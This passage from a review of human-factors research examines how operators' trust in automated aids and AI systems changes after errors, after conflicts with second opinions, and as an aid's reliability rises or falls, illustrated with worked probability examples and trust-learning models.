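A later experiment with professionals had a different result. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) asked 50 licensed pharmacists to compare a picture of the prescribed pills with a picture of a filled bottle. In one block of 100 trials, an AI system showed its assessment from the start. In another, it showed its assessment only if it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. The system was right about 79% of the time. The pharmacists rated their trust from 0 to 100 after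 feedback on their own decision and the AI's.

The difference appeared when the bottle held the right drug but the AI judged it to be the wrong one. Trust fell by 18.1 points when the pharmacist had correctly accepted the bottle and the AI flagged a disagreement. It fell by 10.8 points when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle, so the AI flagged nothing. When the AI's assessment was visible from the start, trust fell by 16.0 points.

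The shared mistake still lowered trust, which supports the first view, but by less than an error that contradicted a pharmacist who was right. The larger fall fits the contrast effect, since the AI had failed where the pharmacist had succeeded. Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists who made the same mistake as the AI shared the blame. The two experiments also differed in that the students saw the aid confirm their wrong answer, while the pharmacists' AI stayed silent and they learned only afterwards that it had agreed with them. The AI's objections also interrupted the pharmacists' work, so annoyance may explain some of the larger fall.

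There were fewer than 30 of these shared mistakes, and the 7.3-point difference has a wide confidence interval, from 0.95 to 13.69. Whether the pharmacist had agreed with the AI made no reliable difference to trust when the AI approved the wrong drug or when it was right. The result for correct AI decisions counts against the second view, because pharmacists did not trust the AI less after a correct objection than after silent agreement.

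### Errors on easy tasks

Operators can often spot an aid's error when they find the task easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested whether such errors damage trust more, in two experiments where people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials.

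In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials, and disagreed with it more often, than people whose aid had failed only on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Errors on trials where people hardly needed the aid thus reduced their trust on trials where it could have helped them.

As with the picture-recognition aid, it can be reasonable to blame an aid more for an error on an easy task if the same tasks are hard for the aid and for people. But many AI systems have different strengths from people and can fail at something simple, like counting the letters in a word, after doing something few people could.

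In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using an AI tool, but found no clear effect. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

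The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because their bids didn't affect the price, participants did best by bidding what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who was indifferent to risk and expected the tool to succeed half the time would bid $0.25.

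Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when the errors were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of about five cents, but it could have missed a smaller one.

The bids measured willingness to use the tool rather than trust, which may partly explain the null result. Participants' expectations of AI, measured by questionnaire, fell slightly more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Anthis and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people thought a model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. Easy errors may therefore change what people think of an aid more than how they use it, although Madhavan and colleagues found a change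 in both.

Another possible reason is that Anthis and colleagues made every error obvious. Participants learned the result of each attempt and saw a summary at the end, so they were as aware of failures on complex diagrams as on simple ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people could learn either pattern equally well. In ordinary use, operators are more likely to miss the aid's errors on hard cases, so errors on easy cases could reduce trust more just because operators notice them more often.

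### Severe and mild errors, early and late

Two errors that an operator notices equally well can still affect trust differently if one could do more harm. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were either military operators or moderators of social media for children. Participants saw 14 images labeled by an AI system, said whether they agreed with each label and then learned the correct one. Afterward, they completed a trust questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

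Most participants saw one wrong label among the 14, and the rest saw none. The error was always a false alarm, in which the system labelled a harmless image as something dangerous or unsuitable. It was either severe or mild, as judged by 117 other people, and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point in between. The table gives average trust in each group.

| Severity of error | At the beginning | At a random point | At the end | No error |
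|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Participants who saw a mild error trusted the system about as much as those who saw no error, whenever the error came, even though they had seen the correct label and knew the system was wrong. This is evidence against a simple version of the first view, in which every known error lowers trust. A severe error at the end lowered trust the most, to 0.68 points below that of the matching group with no errors.

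The two groups that saw no errors still differed by 0.14 points, so differences of about that size between other groups mean little. When Freel and colleagues left out the no-error groups, severity and timing still had significant effects (p = 0.043 and p = 0.047), but the evidence that a late error is especially damaging when it is severe became weaker (p = 0.08).

Some participants explained why one error could outweigh 13 correct labels. One wrote that the system had "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". If a military operator treats a harmless object as a threat, people could die, so a low error rate may not be reassuring.

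Freel and colleagues report that severe late errors hurt trust in the military setting but not on social media, though their results do not show that the two settings differ. A direct test of whether severity and timing worked differently in the two settings was not significant (p = 0.58). In separate comparisons, only the military differences were significant, which is not enough to show a difference between the settings.

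The lower trust after late errors fits Lee and Moray's equation better than Guo and Yang's model. In Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of a fault fades over later trials, so a recent fault matters more. In Guo and Yang's model, successes and failures add to running totals, so one error and 13 successes lead to the same trust in any order. Freel and colleagues mention recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight, and also point out that a late error leaves the system no chance to regain trust. Participants rated their trust only once, straight after the last image, so the experiment cannot show how long the extra loss of trust would have lasted.

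### False alarms and misses

All the errors in that study were false alarms. Researchers disagree about whether misses reduce trust more than false alarms do. The two are hard to compare because they usually differ in how noticeable they are and what harm they do. In a pharmacy, for example, a false alarm means rechecking a correct bottle, while a miss could send a patient home with the wrong drug.

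Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, studied how 30 pharmacists' trust changed when an AI system approved a wrong drug or rejected a right one. The system was right in 82 of 100 trials, and the pharmacists received feedback after each trial, so they knew about both kinds of error. Overall, trust fell further after wrong approvals than after wrong rejections.

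That difference came mostly from the half of the pharmacists who also saw a chart of the system's certainty. Among the others, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.26). Kim and colleagues suggest that the chart made the misses look like confident errors, which people find harder to forgive. Every pharmacist saw the same two misses and 16 false alarms, so anything unusual about those two bottles could have affected the result.

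In the 2026 experiment on the timing of advice, however, trust fell more on average after the AI rejected a right drug (about 16 points) than after it approved a wrong one (about 13) when it showed its assessment from the start. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, and the number of trials they list for each kind of error doesn't match their design, so the evidence is weak. It does suggest that a miss, such as approving a wrong drug, doesn't always reduce trust more than a false alarm, even though it is more dangerous.

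Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tried to make misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid tended to miss collisions for some people and give false alarms for others. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. Madhavan and colleagues also found similar effects for misses and false alarms in their target search.

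Participants in the drone experiment nevertheless followed warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and were more willing to take its silence as a sign of safety when it was prone to false alarms. The earlier example of 100 images, half of them empty, shows why this makes sense. An aid with 33 false alarms and no misses reports troops in 83 images, and 50 of those reports (60%) are correct, while its "no troops" labels are always correct. An aid with 33 misses and no false alarms is always correct when it reports troops, but only 60% of its "no troops" labels are correct. Both aids are 67% reliable, so an operator could reasonably give them the same overall trust rating while treating their warnings and their silence very differently.

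## How operators respond when a second source contradicts the aid

Operators often have another source of information besides the aid, such as a colleague's opinion or a second instrument. When that source contradicts the aid, the operator knows that at least one of them is wrong without waiting for feedback or forming their own judgement, but can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided in mid-air after an air traffic controller contradicted an automated system. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn describe in *In Automation We Trust?* how automated systems directed one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot descended. The second ignored the automation and also descended, following the controller, who was apparently unaware of the other plane's path.

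### What a conflict reveals

Suppose a case has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. The aid is right 90% of the time, a colleague is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The aid is right and the colleague wrong in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), while the colleague is right and the aid wrong in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). The two therefore conflict in 34% of cases, and the aid is right in 79% of those conflicts (27/34).

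The operator should therefore trust the suggestion less than usual but still follow it. Someone who follows the aid in every conflict will be right 90% of the time, the same as if they had ignored the colleague. The colleague's opinion is still useful for deciding what to check. The aid is wrong in 21% of conflicts but in only 5% of agreements (3/66), so an operator who double-checks just the conflicts will examine a third of the cases and catch seven of every ten errors.

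When the aid and a colleague disagree and only two answers are possible, an operator who has already formed a view will always agree with one of them. The resulting two-to-one majority may be reassuring, but it can easily be wrong. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, the colleague and the operator are each right 70% of the time, and all three make independent errors. When the operator and the colleague both disagree with the aid, the aid will still be right 62% of the time. If the aid were right only 80% of the time overall, that figure would fall to 42%, and the operator should go with the majority.

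When targets are rare, the aid's chance of being right in a conflict depends heavily on which source reports the target. Suppose that one sonar image in 100 shows a mine, and that the aid and the colleague are as accurate as before on images with and without mines. In 10,000 images, the aid will report a mine and the colleague will report none 720 times. Only 27 of those images will contain a mine, so the aid will be right in about 4% of these conflicts. When the colleague reports a mine and the aid does not, the aid will be right 99.7% of the time. The aid will be right in 79% of all conflicts combined, but that average is a poor guide to either kind. An operator may still want to examine all 720 images, because a missed mine could kill people.

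Sources that use the same data are likely to share errors, which changes what an operator can infer when they agree or disagree. In the table, the aid is always 90% accurate and the colleague 70% accurate, the two possible answers are equally likely, and the overlap between the two sources' errors varies.

| Overlap of errors | Cases in conflict | Aid right when they conflict | Both right when they agree |
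|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 34% | 79% | 95% |
| Colleague shares all the aid's errors | 20% | 100% | 87.5% |
| No shared errors | 40% | 75% | 100% |

If the colleague makes all the aid's mistakes and some others, the aid is right whenever the two disagree. When they agree, the aid is slightly less likely to be right than its usual 90%.

These calculations assume that the operator knows how reliable each source is. Operators may be unsure, and a conflict could change their trust in either source. Trust ratings given after a conflict show which source people trust more. To find out whether the conflict changed their trust, researchers also need earlier ratings or a comparison group that saw no conflict.

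### Choosing between a person and a machine

Several experiments have used Convoy Leader, a computer task in which participants choose a route for a military convoy. Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, gave 40 people explicit guidance from a human aid and different information from an automated map. The three scenarios had low, moderate and high danger of attack. Participants relied less on the human aid when the danger was greater, which Lyons and Stokes took as a sign that participants relied more on the map. However, participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the two sources.

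Pearson and colleagues point out that Lyons and Stokes did not measure trust and had limited statistical power with a sample of 40. They also question whether the human's recommendations were consistent. Each participant went through several scenarios, so anyone who found the human's advice odd in one might have relied on it less in the next, regardless of the level of danger.

Their own experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 126 students a single conflict. An automated map showed past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity, which implied that one of three routes was the safest. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another route based on separate information. Neither source recommended the third. Pearson, Welk and colleagues report the same sample and questionnaire statistics in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, so the two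 papers appear to describe one experiment.

After choosing a route, the students rated their trust in each source, their workload and the risk. Students whose reported workload was one standard deviation higher trusted the map 0.25 standard deviations less on average. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (0.23), but perceived risk was not detectably related to trust in the map. Students who were more trusting in general trusted both sources more, and these links were stronger (0.33 for the map and 0.50 for the officer).

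Pearson and colleagues suggest that students under a heavy workload were less able to judge whether the map was trustworthy. But low trust could also have increased the workload, since students who doubted the map had more to think about. The researchers asked about workload and risk afterwards and did not vary either, so they cannot tell which came first. Answers to the workload questionnaire were also inconsistent, with a reliability coefficient of 0.49, when researchers usually want at least 0.7.

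The finding on risk seems to contradict Lyons and Stokes, whose participants relied less on the human when the danger was greater. However, Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and recorded choices, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the situation felt and how much they trusted each source. The students' choices did not follow their trust ratings closely. Slightly more students chose the officer's route than the map's, but the difference could have been due to chance, and neither workload nor perceived risk had a detectable effect on the choice.

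The officer and the map also differed in more than whether they were human or machine. The officer gave an explicit recommendation based on information that students could not see, while the map showed the bomb sites and left students to work out the best route themselves. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that the map was not automation in the full sense.

*Leading the Convoy* compares what appear to be the same students with 29 members of special operations forces. A larger share of the military group chose the route that neither source had recommended (p = 0.011). This can be reasonable, because with three routes both sources may be wrong. If each source recommends the safest route half the time, and their errors are independent and split evenly between the other two routes, then when they disagree, both will be wrong 20% of the time. The military group averaged 38 years old, compared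 with 19 for the students, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

Pilots also have to choose between conflicting sources. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* describes a survey of 108 airline, corporate and general aviation pilots. Their most common conflicts were over weather information, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, a portable device that holds charts and other flight information. Most trusted the certified system because it was accurate, reliable and up to date, and because they knew where its information came from.

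Most pilots also acted on the certified system, but trust was only one of their reasons. They had trained on it, they had to use it, and it indicated the more hazardous situation. It can be sensible to act on the more hazardous report even if it is probably wrong, so pilots do not always act on the instrument they trust more. For example, if a pilot thinks there is a 20% chance that a reported storm is real, a detour is worthwhile if flying through the storm would be more than five times as bad as the detour.

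The survey shows which source the pilots trusted during a conflict, but not that the conflict reduced their trust in the other source, which they may never have trusted much.

### Whether a conflict changes trust

An experiment on sonar mine detection comes closer to answering this because it measured trust before and after people worked with two advisers. In a judge-advisor task, fifty students judged whether each of 340 seabed images showed a mine, with advice from an automated aid and a human "co-commander". The co-commander was a member of the research team, and a program supplied the advice.

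Both advisers were right about 70% of the time. The co-commander made as many false alarms as misses. For half the students, the aid gave false alarms on 25% of the images and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other half these figures were reversed. The students had practised with feedback but received none during the main task.

Students' trust in the aid fell over the session, but the aid's false-alarm rate had no detectable effect on that trust. Students whose aid gave few false alarms, and therefore missed many mines, trusted the co-commander more than students whose aid gave more false alarms. They also became more confident in their own ability over the session, while the other group's confidence did not change reliably.

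The researchers suggest that when students or the co-commander found mines that the aid had missed, students credited themselves and the co-commander but did not blame the aid. Rough calculations support this. If half the images contained mines and the aid's and co-commander's errors were independent, the two would have disagreed on about 41% of images in both groups. But the co-commander would have reported a mine that the aid had not on about 30% of images in the group whose aid missed many mines, and on only 11% in the other group. Students who judged the aid by how often the co-commander contradicted it would therefore have trusted both versions equally, but the co-commander would have seemed more observant when paired with the aid that missed many mines.

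The aid's description may also have protected students' trust in it. The researchers told students that the aid compared objects in the images with known features of mines, so students had a reason to excuse a false alarm over a similarly shaped rock. With only 25 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on trust in the aid. The difference in trust in the co-commander was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

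Conflicts with the co-commander may not have caused the fall in trust in the aid. Students could also see when the aid disagreed with their own first impression, and no group worked without a co-commander for comparison. Every conflict between the advisers gave students a reason to doubt both, yet trust in the co-commander stayed level. The researchers had expected people to judge the aid more harshly, because people tend to assume automation is nearly perfect until they see it fail, but expect other people to make mistakes.

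However, people do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had participants search for terrorists, civilians and bombs in video from ground robots during a simulated search of an office building. Two agents helped them, presented as two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. After an agent made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human agent than with a robot that had made the same mistake.

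Ross also found that participants could tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, but when two agents differed in reliability, each affected how much participants trusted and relied on the other. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether the agents seemed to be humans, similar robots or different robots. Because Ross varied the agents' reliability rather than how often they contradicted each other, the results don't show how operators respond to a single conflict.

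Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied conflicts in which people found out who was wrong. Their 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some groups, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Then either an AI assistant flagged the mistake, automatically or when the adviser consulted it, or the adviser found the mistake in a rule book. All participants ended up with a valid schedule.

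Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though someone had corrected it. But they trusted the AI no more when it caught a mistake than when there was none to catch. The loss of trust in the adviser fits the view that known errors lower trust. The AI may have gained nothing because participants already expected it to check schedules correctly, or because they saw the adviser as responsible for the result. Kim and colleagues favour the second explanation, although they did not ask participants who was responsible.

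The AI was right every time it intervened, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to an unjustified objection. About 109 participants worked with the AI, so the experiment could have missed a small rise in trust. Participants also received advice rather than making the expert decision themselves, and they did not have to work out which source to believe, as an operator facing an unresolved conflict would.

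### How a second opinion affects reliance on AI

Other experiments on conflicting advice measure what people decide instead of how much they trust each source. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw an AI model's answer for each of 20 reviews, and the model was right on 15. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's judgement.

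When the second opinion contradicted the AI, participants followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate this effect for a typical participant and review, with a second opinion from someone who usually agreed with the AI. The chance of following a correct AI answer falls from about 87% with no second opinion to 67% when that person disagrees. For a wrong AI answer, it falls from about 79% to 55%. Second opinions led participants to reject more wrong answers but also more right ones, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

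Some of the people who supplied the second opinions were poor judges. For one group of participants, the second opinions agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 75%, those opinions could have been right on at most 55%, barely better than guessing. Participants in this group still relied on the AI less than those in any other group. They responded to the contradictions without giving enough weight to how unreliable the second opinions were.

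In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. The opinions were actually the same human judgements as before, and the label did not detectably change their effect on reliance. In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Among those who asked at least once, some followed fewer wrong AI answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. These participants chose to ask, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

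One dissenting AI adviser on a panel can weaken the influence of the rest. In the first study in *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or dating choices with advice from one, three or five AI models. Each model was right 70% of the time. Participants changed their first answer about income in 84% of cases when all three members of a panel contradicted it, but in 44% when only two did. The rate also fell in the other tasks, from 56% to 28% for reoffending and from 63% to 35% for dating.

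Some of this caution is sensible. If the models' errors were independent, a unanimous panel of three would be right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one majority would be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single model. In the income task, a dissenting model made participants more likely to keep a right answer when the majority was wrong (60%, compared with 21% when the panel was unanimous). But it also made them less likely to adopt a right answer from the majority (46%, compared with 90%).

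When a panel of five split three to two, its advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. The researchers attribute this to confusion. Participants also had little to gain from the advice, because a three-to-two majority would be right 70% of the time under the same assumption, and they were already right about 64% of the time on their own. However, a two-to-one majority would be just as reliable, and split panels of three did improve accuracy, so confusion may have played some part.

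In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied conflict within a single AI system. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The combined assessment was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate ones agreed.

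| Separate assessments | Shown to participants | Followed right verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Conflicted | No | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Conflicted | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Seeing the assessments agree made participants more likely to follow the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them conflict made almost no difference. Agreement did not indicate accuracy in this experiment, but participants could not have known that, and agreement between independent sources would normally be a sign of accuracy. Here, the same model had produced both assessments, so they could easily share errors. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated the assessments as independent confirmation.

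It is less clear why the visible conflicts had no effect, when contradictory second opinions on film reviews did. Participants may have treated the combined verdict as final because the system had already considered both assessments, whereas the AI in the film review study had not considered the second opinion. Mishra and colleagues also note that the assessments based on photographs tended to favour a reasonable price, so participants may not have seen a conflict as a strong warning. The researchers did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, and gave them no feedback to help them learn what a conflict meant.

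## Whether trust comes to match the aid's reliability over time

A drop in trust after a wrong suggestion is appropriate if the operator trusted the aid more than its reliability justified, but it worsens calibration if trust was already too low. To tell which has happened, researchers have to track trust over many suggestions and compare it with the aid's reliability. This is harder when reliability changes, because the appropriate level of trust changes too.

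### Aids that improve or deteriorate

Two online experiments measured people's trust while an aid's reliability rose or fell. Participants judged whether a pattern of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49 and the pattern appeared for only 1.2 seconds. The aid gave its answer before the pattern appeared, and participants received no feedback. Every ten trials, they rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" on a slider from 0 to 100.

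In the first experiment, 98 people each completed six blocks of 50 trials. For 53 of them, the aid's reliability rose by ten percentage points per block, from 50% to 100%. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary, but not when or in which direction.

Trust fell over the session in both groups. In the group whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly while the aid was perfect and then declined, lagging behind the fall in reliability. In the group whose aid got better, trust declined steadily and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid was always right.

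In the second experiment, 49 new people used an aid whose reliability started at 70%, rose to 80% and 90%, and was then 100% for three blocks. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that an aid should be about 70% reliable before people start using it.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers compared the new group with the improving-aid group from the first experiment, but the two groups' aids differed in more than their starting reliability. The new group's aid was right 90% of the time over the whole session and perfect for 150 trials, while the earlier group's aid was right 75% of the time and perfect for 50 trials. The new group also trusted its aid less in the first block than the earlier group had trusted an aid that was no better than chance, so participants do not seem to have judged the starting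 reliability well.

Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them, and agreement is more informative to people who are good at the task. This may be why reliability affected trust more when participants were confident in their own ability. But the aid would also have agreed with participants more often as it improved, so their reliance on agreement does not explain why trust kept falling. The researchers suggest that early failures may have led participants to disregard the aid, but participants cannot have disregarded it completely, because their accuracy improved along with the aid's.

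Feedback does not necessarily make trust follow changes in an aid's reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which the aid's reliability changed and people received immediate feedback. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow later changes, although their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability.

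### Advice that gets worse and then recovers

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance instead of trust ratings. Its 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the true figure. The recommendations were at first within 1.5 percentage points of the true figure, then off by up to 10 points for 20 trials, then accurate again.

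The table shows average errors in percentage points and the average weight of advice, which is 0 if people ignore the recommendation and 1 if they adopt it fully. The last column is a rough calculation of the weight that would have made the second estimates most accurate, assuming that participants' errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the errors in the advice.

| Phase | Error of first estimate | Error of advice | Weight of advice | Best weight |
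|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Less accurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

When the advice became poor, participants lowered the weight they gave it from 0.57 to 0.32. This was good calibration, because 0.32 was about what the poor advice deserved. But they gave the accurate advice too little weight, both before and after the poor advice. When the advice became accurate again, the weight they gave it rose by just over half of the earlier drop.

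Practice might explain part of the shortfall, since participants' first estimates had improved and they needed less help. But the improvement was too small to change the best weight on the advice much. Their second estimates were also less accurate in the last phase than in the first (an average error of 1.79 points, compared with 1.58), so relying less on the advice hurt their accuracy. The 0.46 figure is an average over the whole last phase, so it includes trials on which people were still regaining trust.

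Most of the fall in the weight participants gave the advice came after feedback. On the first trial of the poor phase, before they could learn that the advice had become less accurate, they gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. The evidence for this small drop is weak.

The averaging in the paper's title takes place within each trial. The person moves a fixed share of the way from their first estimate to the advice:

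second estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 46% blue and the advice is 52%, the average weight in the first phase, 0.57, gives a second estimate of 49.4%. A weight of 0.32 gives 47.9%, and a weight of 0.46 gives 48.8%. If the advice were 58%, twice as far from the first estimate, the person would move twice as far at the same weight.

When an aid's advice is further from their own estimate, people might doubt the aid and move a smaller share of the way towards it, doubt themselves and move a larger share, or move the same share regardless. Love and colleagues fitted all three patterns to each person's answers. The fixed share fitted best for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last. The smaller share fitted best for only 10 and 17, and nobody showed that pattern in both phases. Larger disagreements therefore did not usually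 make people discount the advice more, which counts against a simple version of the view that disagreement lowers trust, at least when people receive feedback.

A fixed share describes how people use advice once they have settled on a weight, but it doesn't explain why the weight stayed low after the advice improved. Love and colleagues suggest that people form an expectation of how widely the advice varies. A single 5-point error disproves an expectation that the advice will fall within 1.5 points of the truth. One accurate recommendation is weaker evidence against an expectation of errors of up to 10 points, because such an aid would be within 1.5 points 15% of the time by chance. Three such recommendations in a row would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so this account explains a slow start to the recovery better than a lasting shortfall.

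### How averaging past experience delays recovery

Incomplete recovery can look like a grudge, as if the operator felt betrayed by the aid. A different kind of averaging, over past experience, can produce it without any such reaction. Suppose an operator keeps an estimate of the aid's reliability and updates it after each suggestion, counting a right one as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

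If an operator estimates the aid's reliability at 0.80 and has a learning rate of 0.2, one wrong suggestion lowers the estimate to 0.64 and a second lowers it to 0.51. Right suggestions then raise it to 0.61, 0.69, 0.75 and 0.80. It takes four right suggestions to make up for two wrong ones, even though the operator learns from both at the same rate.

The same thing happens over longer periods. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time for 20 suggestions, 50% for the next 20 and 90% for the 20 after that. The table compares an operator who weights all past suggestions equally with one who uses the updating rule, which gives recent suggestions more weight. The rule starts from 0.90 and has a learning rate of 0.05.

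| Estimated reliability | After 20 good trials | After 20 poor trials | After 20 more good trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for all suggestions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| More weight for recent suggestions | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Both operators' trust ends below 0.90, although the aid is as reliable as it was at the start. The first operator has regained a third of the trust they lost, and the second nearly two thirds. The second recovers faster because old errors affect their trust less over time.

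Averaging does not fully explain slow recovery. In the colour-identification experiment, the improving aid's overall record rose from 50% after the first block to 75% after the last. If people were averaging, trust among those who started with high expectations should have fallen at first and then risen, but it never rose.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models of how people learn, using the answers of 240 people. Participants classified ships with an aid's help. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that its next answer would be correct. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back. Participants' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully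 reach it.

The best model overall has two running estimates that follow the updating rule above, one slow and one fast. A person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, since a large gap suggests that the aid has changed. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the gap that triggered a switch was 0.31. If both estimates start at 0.85, one error lowers the slow one to 0.82 and the fast one to 0.55, and the person reports 0.82. A second error lowers them to 0.80 and 0.36, so the person reports 0.36. One right answer then narrows the gap enough for the person to return to the slow estimate, now 0.81. Reported trust can therefore fall sharply after a short run of errors and recover almost at once, while the slow estimate remains below its starting value.

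A model that gave equal weight to all past experience did poorly because participants reacted strongly to the aid's latest answer. No single model suited everyone. A model with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of the people whose answers clearly favoured one model, depending on the condition. The slider returned to 50% before every answer, which may have drawn estimates towards the middle.

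### Three patterns of trust

Guo and Yang also found large differences between people. They sorted their 39 participants into three types by average trust and by how closely their Beta model fit each person's ratings. The model closely fit the ratings of Bayesian decision makers, while disbelievers had very low trust throughout and oscillators had trust that swung widely. Bhat and colleagues found the same three types among people searching houses with a drone's advice, and the oscillators in that study reported more frustration than the Bayesian decision makers.

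Those aids were right at least 70% of the time. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tested whether the types also appear with less reliable aids. In 100 ten-second trials, 130 people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for threats in drone photographs on a separate display. They could see only one display at a time. A detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time announced "Danger" or "Clear", and participants could accept this or switch displays to check the photographs. After each trial, they received feedback and rated their trust.

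| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust, from 0 to 1 (geometric mean) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Tracking score, out of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score, out of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |

Because the disbelievers had little trust in the aid, they checked the photographs more often. This lost them tracking points, but their detection scores were not reliably better. Their total score averaged 963, compared with 1,082 for the Bayesian decision makers.

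Most of the 130 people trusted the detector a good deal more than the overall level of 0.41, and about a fifth hardly trusted it at all. Reading 0.41 as mild distrust across the group would therefore be misleading. A training course that tried to raise everyone's trust would be unnecessary for many of the first group and probably too weak for the second.

A group's mean trust rating can match an aid's reliability even when nobody in the group is calibrated. If an aid is right 70% of the time, and seven people rate it at 0.85 while three rate it at 0.35, the mean is 0.70. Averages can also hide changes over time. If one person's ratings run 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and another's run 0.3, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, their mean stays at 0.6.

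The names of the types can be misleading, however. Bayesian decision makers are people whose ratings the Beta model predicts well, but under that model trust can still settle far from the aid's true reliability. The model predicts oscillators' ratings badly. Some of them may consistently follow a different rule, such as the fast and slow estimates in the ship experiment, which would also make their trust jump. The sorting method also divides people into groups whether or not natural boundaries exist between them.

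Chung and Yang tried to predict people's types from personality and attitude questionnaires. Disbelievers expected less of automation from the start, while oscillators tended to be more extraverted and to report more positive moods. A model using seven such traits identified the right type 70% of the time. Overall, this was no more accurate than labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 participants were in that group, but the model identified disbelievers and oscillators fairly well.

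### Predicting trust from bodily signals and behaviour

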